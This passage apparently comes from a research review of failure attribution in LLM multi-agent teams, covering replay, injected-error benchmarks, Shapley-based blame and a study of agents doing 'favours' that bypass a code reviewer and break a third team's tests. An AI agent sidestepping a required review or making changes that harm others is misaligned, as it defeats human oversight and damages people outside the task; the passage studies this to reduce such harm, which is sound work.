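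This standard is a proposal that Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied to an agent's failure. They did show why the measurement matters, using 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. The saved states omitted the current position in the random-number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference.

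That test used no language model, and the final grade never changed. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers, so an investigator would have to compare averages over many reruns.

Side effects add another difficulty, because if an agent has deleted a file, removing the deletion from the log does not bring the file back. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a repaired log and a damaged environment would not normally occur together. A rerun can measure the full effect of the deletion only if it starts before the deletion or also restores the file.

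### Failures made to order

Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures. In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with runs in which a team solved its task. They choose one or more agents and the errors each should make. A language model then either alters what a chosen agent reads or replaces what it writes, for example by putting an infinite loop into its code. If the team now fails, the run is added to the dataset with the planned errors as its label. This produced 9,533 labelled failures from six kinds of team.

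Aegis generates each run afresh, so the steps before the injected error may also change. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, avoids this by replaying the successful run exactly up to the error. *AgenTracer* uses both replays and injected errors to train a small model as a judge. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, this judge found 20.7% of the error steps in the hand-crafted runs and 37.3% of those in the algorithm-generated runs, fewer than EMFA found.

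Injected errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. BLADE found the exact step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs with injected errors, but in only 31.0% of those that failed naturally. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the recording also revealed the injected step, because it was the only step whose text differed from the team's own progress record. A method that could read that record might score well without diagnosing anything. Guo and colleagues removed it before testing.

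Joint harm may also have no single culprit, unlike the harm from an injected error. In Case II, three robots contribute equally, so a label that names one would omit the other two, and a judge trained on such labels would learn to blame only one robot.

Aegis allows a label to name several agents, which fits joint harm better than a label that names one. But it checks only that the run fails after the errors are injected, which doesn't establish that every error was necessary for the failure. If errors by agents A and B cause the failure and an error by agent D makes no difference, the label still names all three.

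Other benchmarks relax the single label. *POIROT* (2026) introduces BLAME, a benchmark with a clinical rehabilitation team and a trading team, in which several agents can be at fault. A prediction counts as correct only if it is right about every agent. A BLAME label could mark A, B and C in Case II and leave out D, but it couldn't show how much each contributed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects labels from several experts, since one failure can have several plausible explanations. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) still labels one agent and one step, but also reports how often a prediction falls within a fixed distance of the labelled step.

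### Shapley shares from a single log

The Shapley value can divide credit or blame among several agents, but calculating it normally requires rerunning the team with different members missing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates it from one log.

Their method needs a scoring guide that gives points for specific items in the team's answer. A language model traces each item back through the log and works out which groups of agents would have been enough to produce it. In one medical example, the diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agents A and B reach it together, and C reaches it alone, so the support for it is

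(A ∧ B) ∨ C

The Shapley value of this formula gives 6.67 points to C and 1.67 each to A and B. The prescription is worth 20 points and needs A, B and D, who get 6.67 each. The totals are 8.33 each for A and B, and 6.67 each for C and D.

The same notation can describe Case II, where it gives the same shares as the ordinary Shapley value. The difficult part is getting the right formula from the log.

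Jiang and colleagues tested this method on 50 medical questions with three agents. The shares it assigned had a rank correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time. The method needed about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. With four agents, the correlation fell to 0.67.

However, the agents in this test worked on separate parts of the question, and a program combined their answers. This design suits a comparison with the Shapley value but leaves out the interaction that produces joint side effects. The reference values were also uncertain. In 15 of the cases, three runs of the same judge disagreed on 22% of the scoring items for at least one group of agents. Jiang and colleagues excluded items with such disagreements.

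They also tried four workflows in which agents built on one another's work. When they planted moderate or strong errors in each agent's output, the resulting losses had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the agents' shares of the credit. But credit for a good result is an unreliable guide to how much harm an agent could do, because corrupting the output of some agents that contributed little could still ruin the result.

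The failures most relevant to side effects involve penalties. One item, worth −10 points, concerned whether the answer told the patient unconditionally to seek immediate care. Agent A attached conditions to this advice, and B and C didn't give it. By exact calculation, no group of agents met the requirement, but according to the method, B or C would have met it without A. Jiang and colleagues explain that the method failed to distinguish causing a violation from avoiding one.

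In another case, none of the three agents clearly opposed an unproven treatment, which led to a 9-point penalty. Any one agent's failure would have been enough to trigger the penalty, so each should be assigned 3 points. The method assigned all 9 to B, whose wording was the most noticeable.

Jiang and colleagues report these mistakes as individual cases, so nobody knows how often they occur. They are a serious concern for side effects, which enter the calculation as penalties, because a planner that confused causing harm with avoiding it would penalise the wrong agents.

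### Favours that harm someone else

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) measured side effects directly. Two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, work in the same codebase on separate tasks and share no reward. Only a file's owner can edit it. If Alice needs a change to Bob's file, she is supposed to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer is unavailable, Bob may make the change for her, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favour. Bob has permission to edit the file, but the favour bypasses the review and can break the software of a third team that takes no part in the conversation.

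For example, Alice may need ten-character product codes, but a shared function produces eight-character ones. If Bob changes the function to produce ten characters, every other team's codes change too. Bob could instead add an optional setting that leaves the default at eight. Every task that can cause harm has a careful alternative like this.

The harm fits the definition of a joint side effect fairly well. Alice can't edit the file, and Bob's own task doesn't require the change, so neither would break the third team's software by working alone. Both can also succeed at their tasks while the software breaks, so a method that explains failed tasks would overlook many of these cases.

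A program identifies a harmful favour by undoing only that favour's changes and rerunning the third team's tests. If the failing tests now pass, the favour caused the harm. The difference reward is based on the same comparison, which is reliable here because code can be restored and tested exactly. It would still miss overdetermined harm, such as when either of two edits would break a test on its own.

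Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on tasks where harm was possible damaged the third team's software. The share ranged from almost zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in one condition.

### Blame as feedback

Choudhury and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce the harm, running 200 tasks per condition on one model, GPT-6 Luna. Every task had both a harmful and a careful solution. The numbers of harmful favours below are calculated from the reported percentages.

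| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Number of harmful favours | Tasks on which the requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback about harm | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 70.5% |
| Raw error report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 83.0% |
| Causal report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 83.5% |

Under the penalty, both agents lose 10 points for each of the other teams' tests that fails, whoever caused the failure. The penalty halved the number of harmful favours without dividing blame between the agents. But the agents also helped each other less, and the requester's success rate fell by seven percentage points. In one pair of runs, the owner made a harmless change when there was no penalty. With the penalty, the owner endorsed the same change but didn't make it, and the requester kept asking the absent reviewer.

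Before the next task, the reports describe what the previous changes broke, but they deduct no points. Harmful favours fell by about as much as under the penalty, while favours overall became more common. The penalty still produced the fewest harmful favours, 34 compared with 36 under the causal report, but there were 33 more favours overall under the causal report. Success rose less than the number of favours because seven of the favours under the causal report failed to complete the requester's task.

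The last two rows compare two reports that both assign blame, the causal one more precisely. The paper's main text describes the raw report as a list of edited files, but the example in its appendix also includes the author and the file whose restoration repairs the failing tests. The causal report adds the exact item in that file and confirmation that restoring this item alone is enough.

The experiment supports telling agents about the harm they have caused, but it can't show whether naming the responsible agent helps, because it has no condition in which the agents learn what broke but not who broke it. It also doesn't establish that greater precision helps. The difference between 25.5% and 20.7% is small enough to be due to chance with these numbers of favours, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for this comparison. The drop from 43.9% is large enough that it is unlikely to be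 due to chance.

Feedback also leaves the other problem unsolved, because every favour still bypasses the review. When agents were instructed to make only the changes their own tasks required, they did no favours, but the requesters completed none of their tasks. As a compromise, Choudhury and colleagues propose allowing outside help only after a check has shown it to be safe. They prove that this would prevent harm if the check never approved a harmful change, but they have not tested it. A simpler remedy, keeping the reviewer available throughout, worked in a smaller test of 100 tasks per condition. The agents did no favours, and requesters succeeded on 93% of their tasks, up from 54% when the reviewer was available only at the start.
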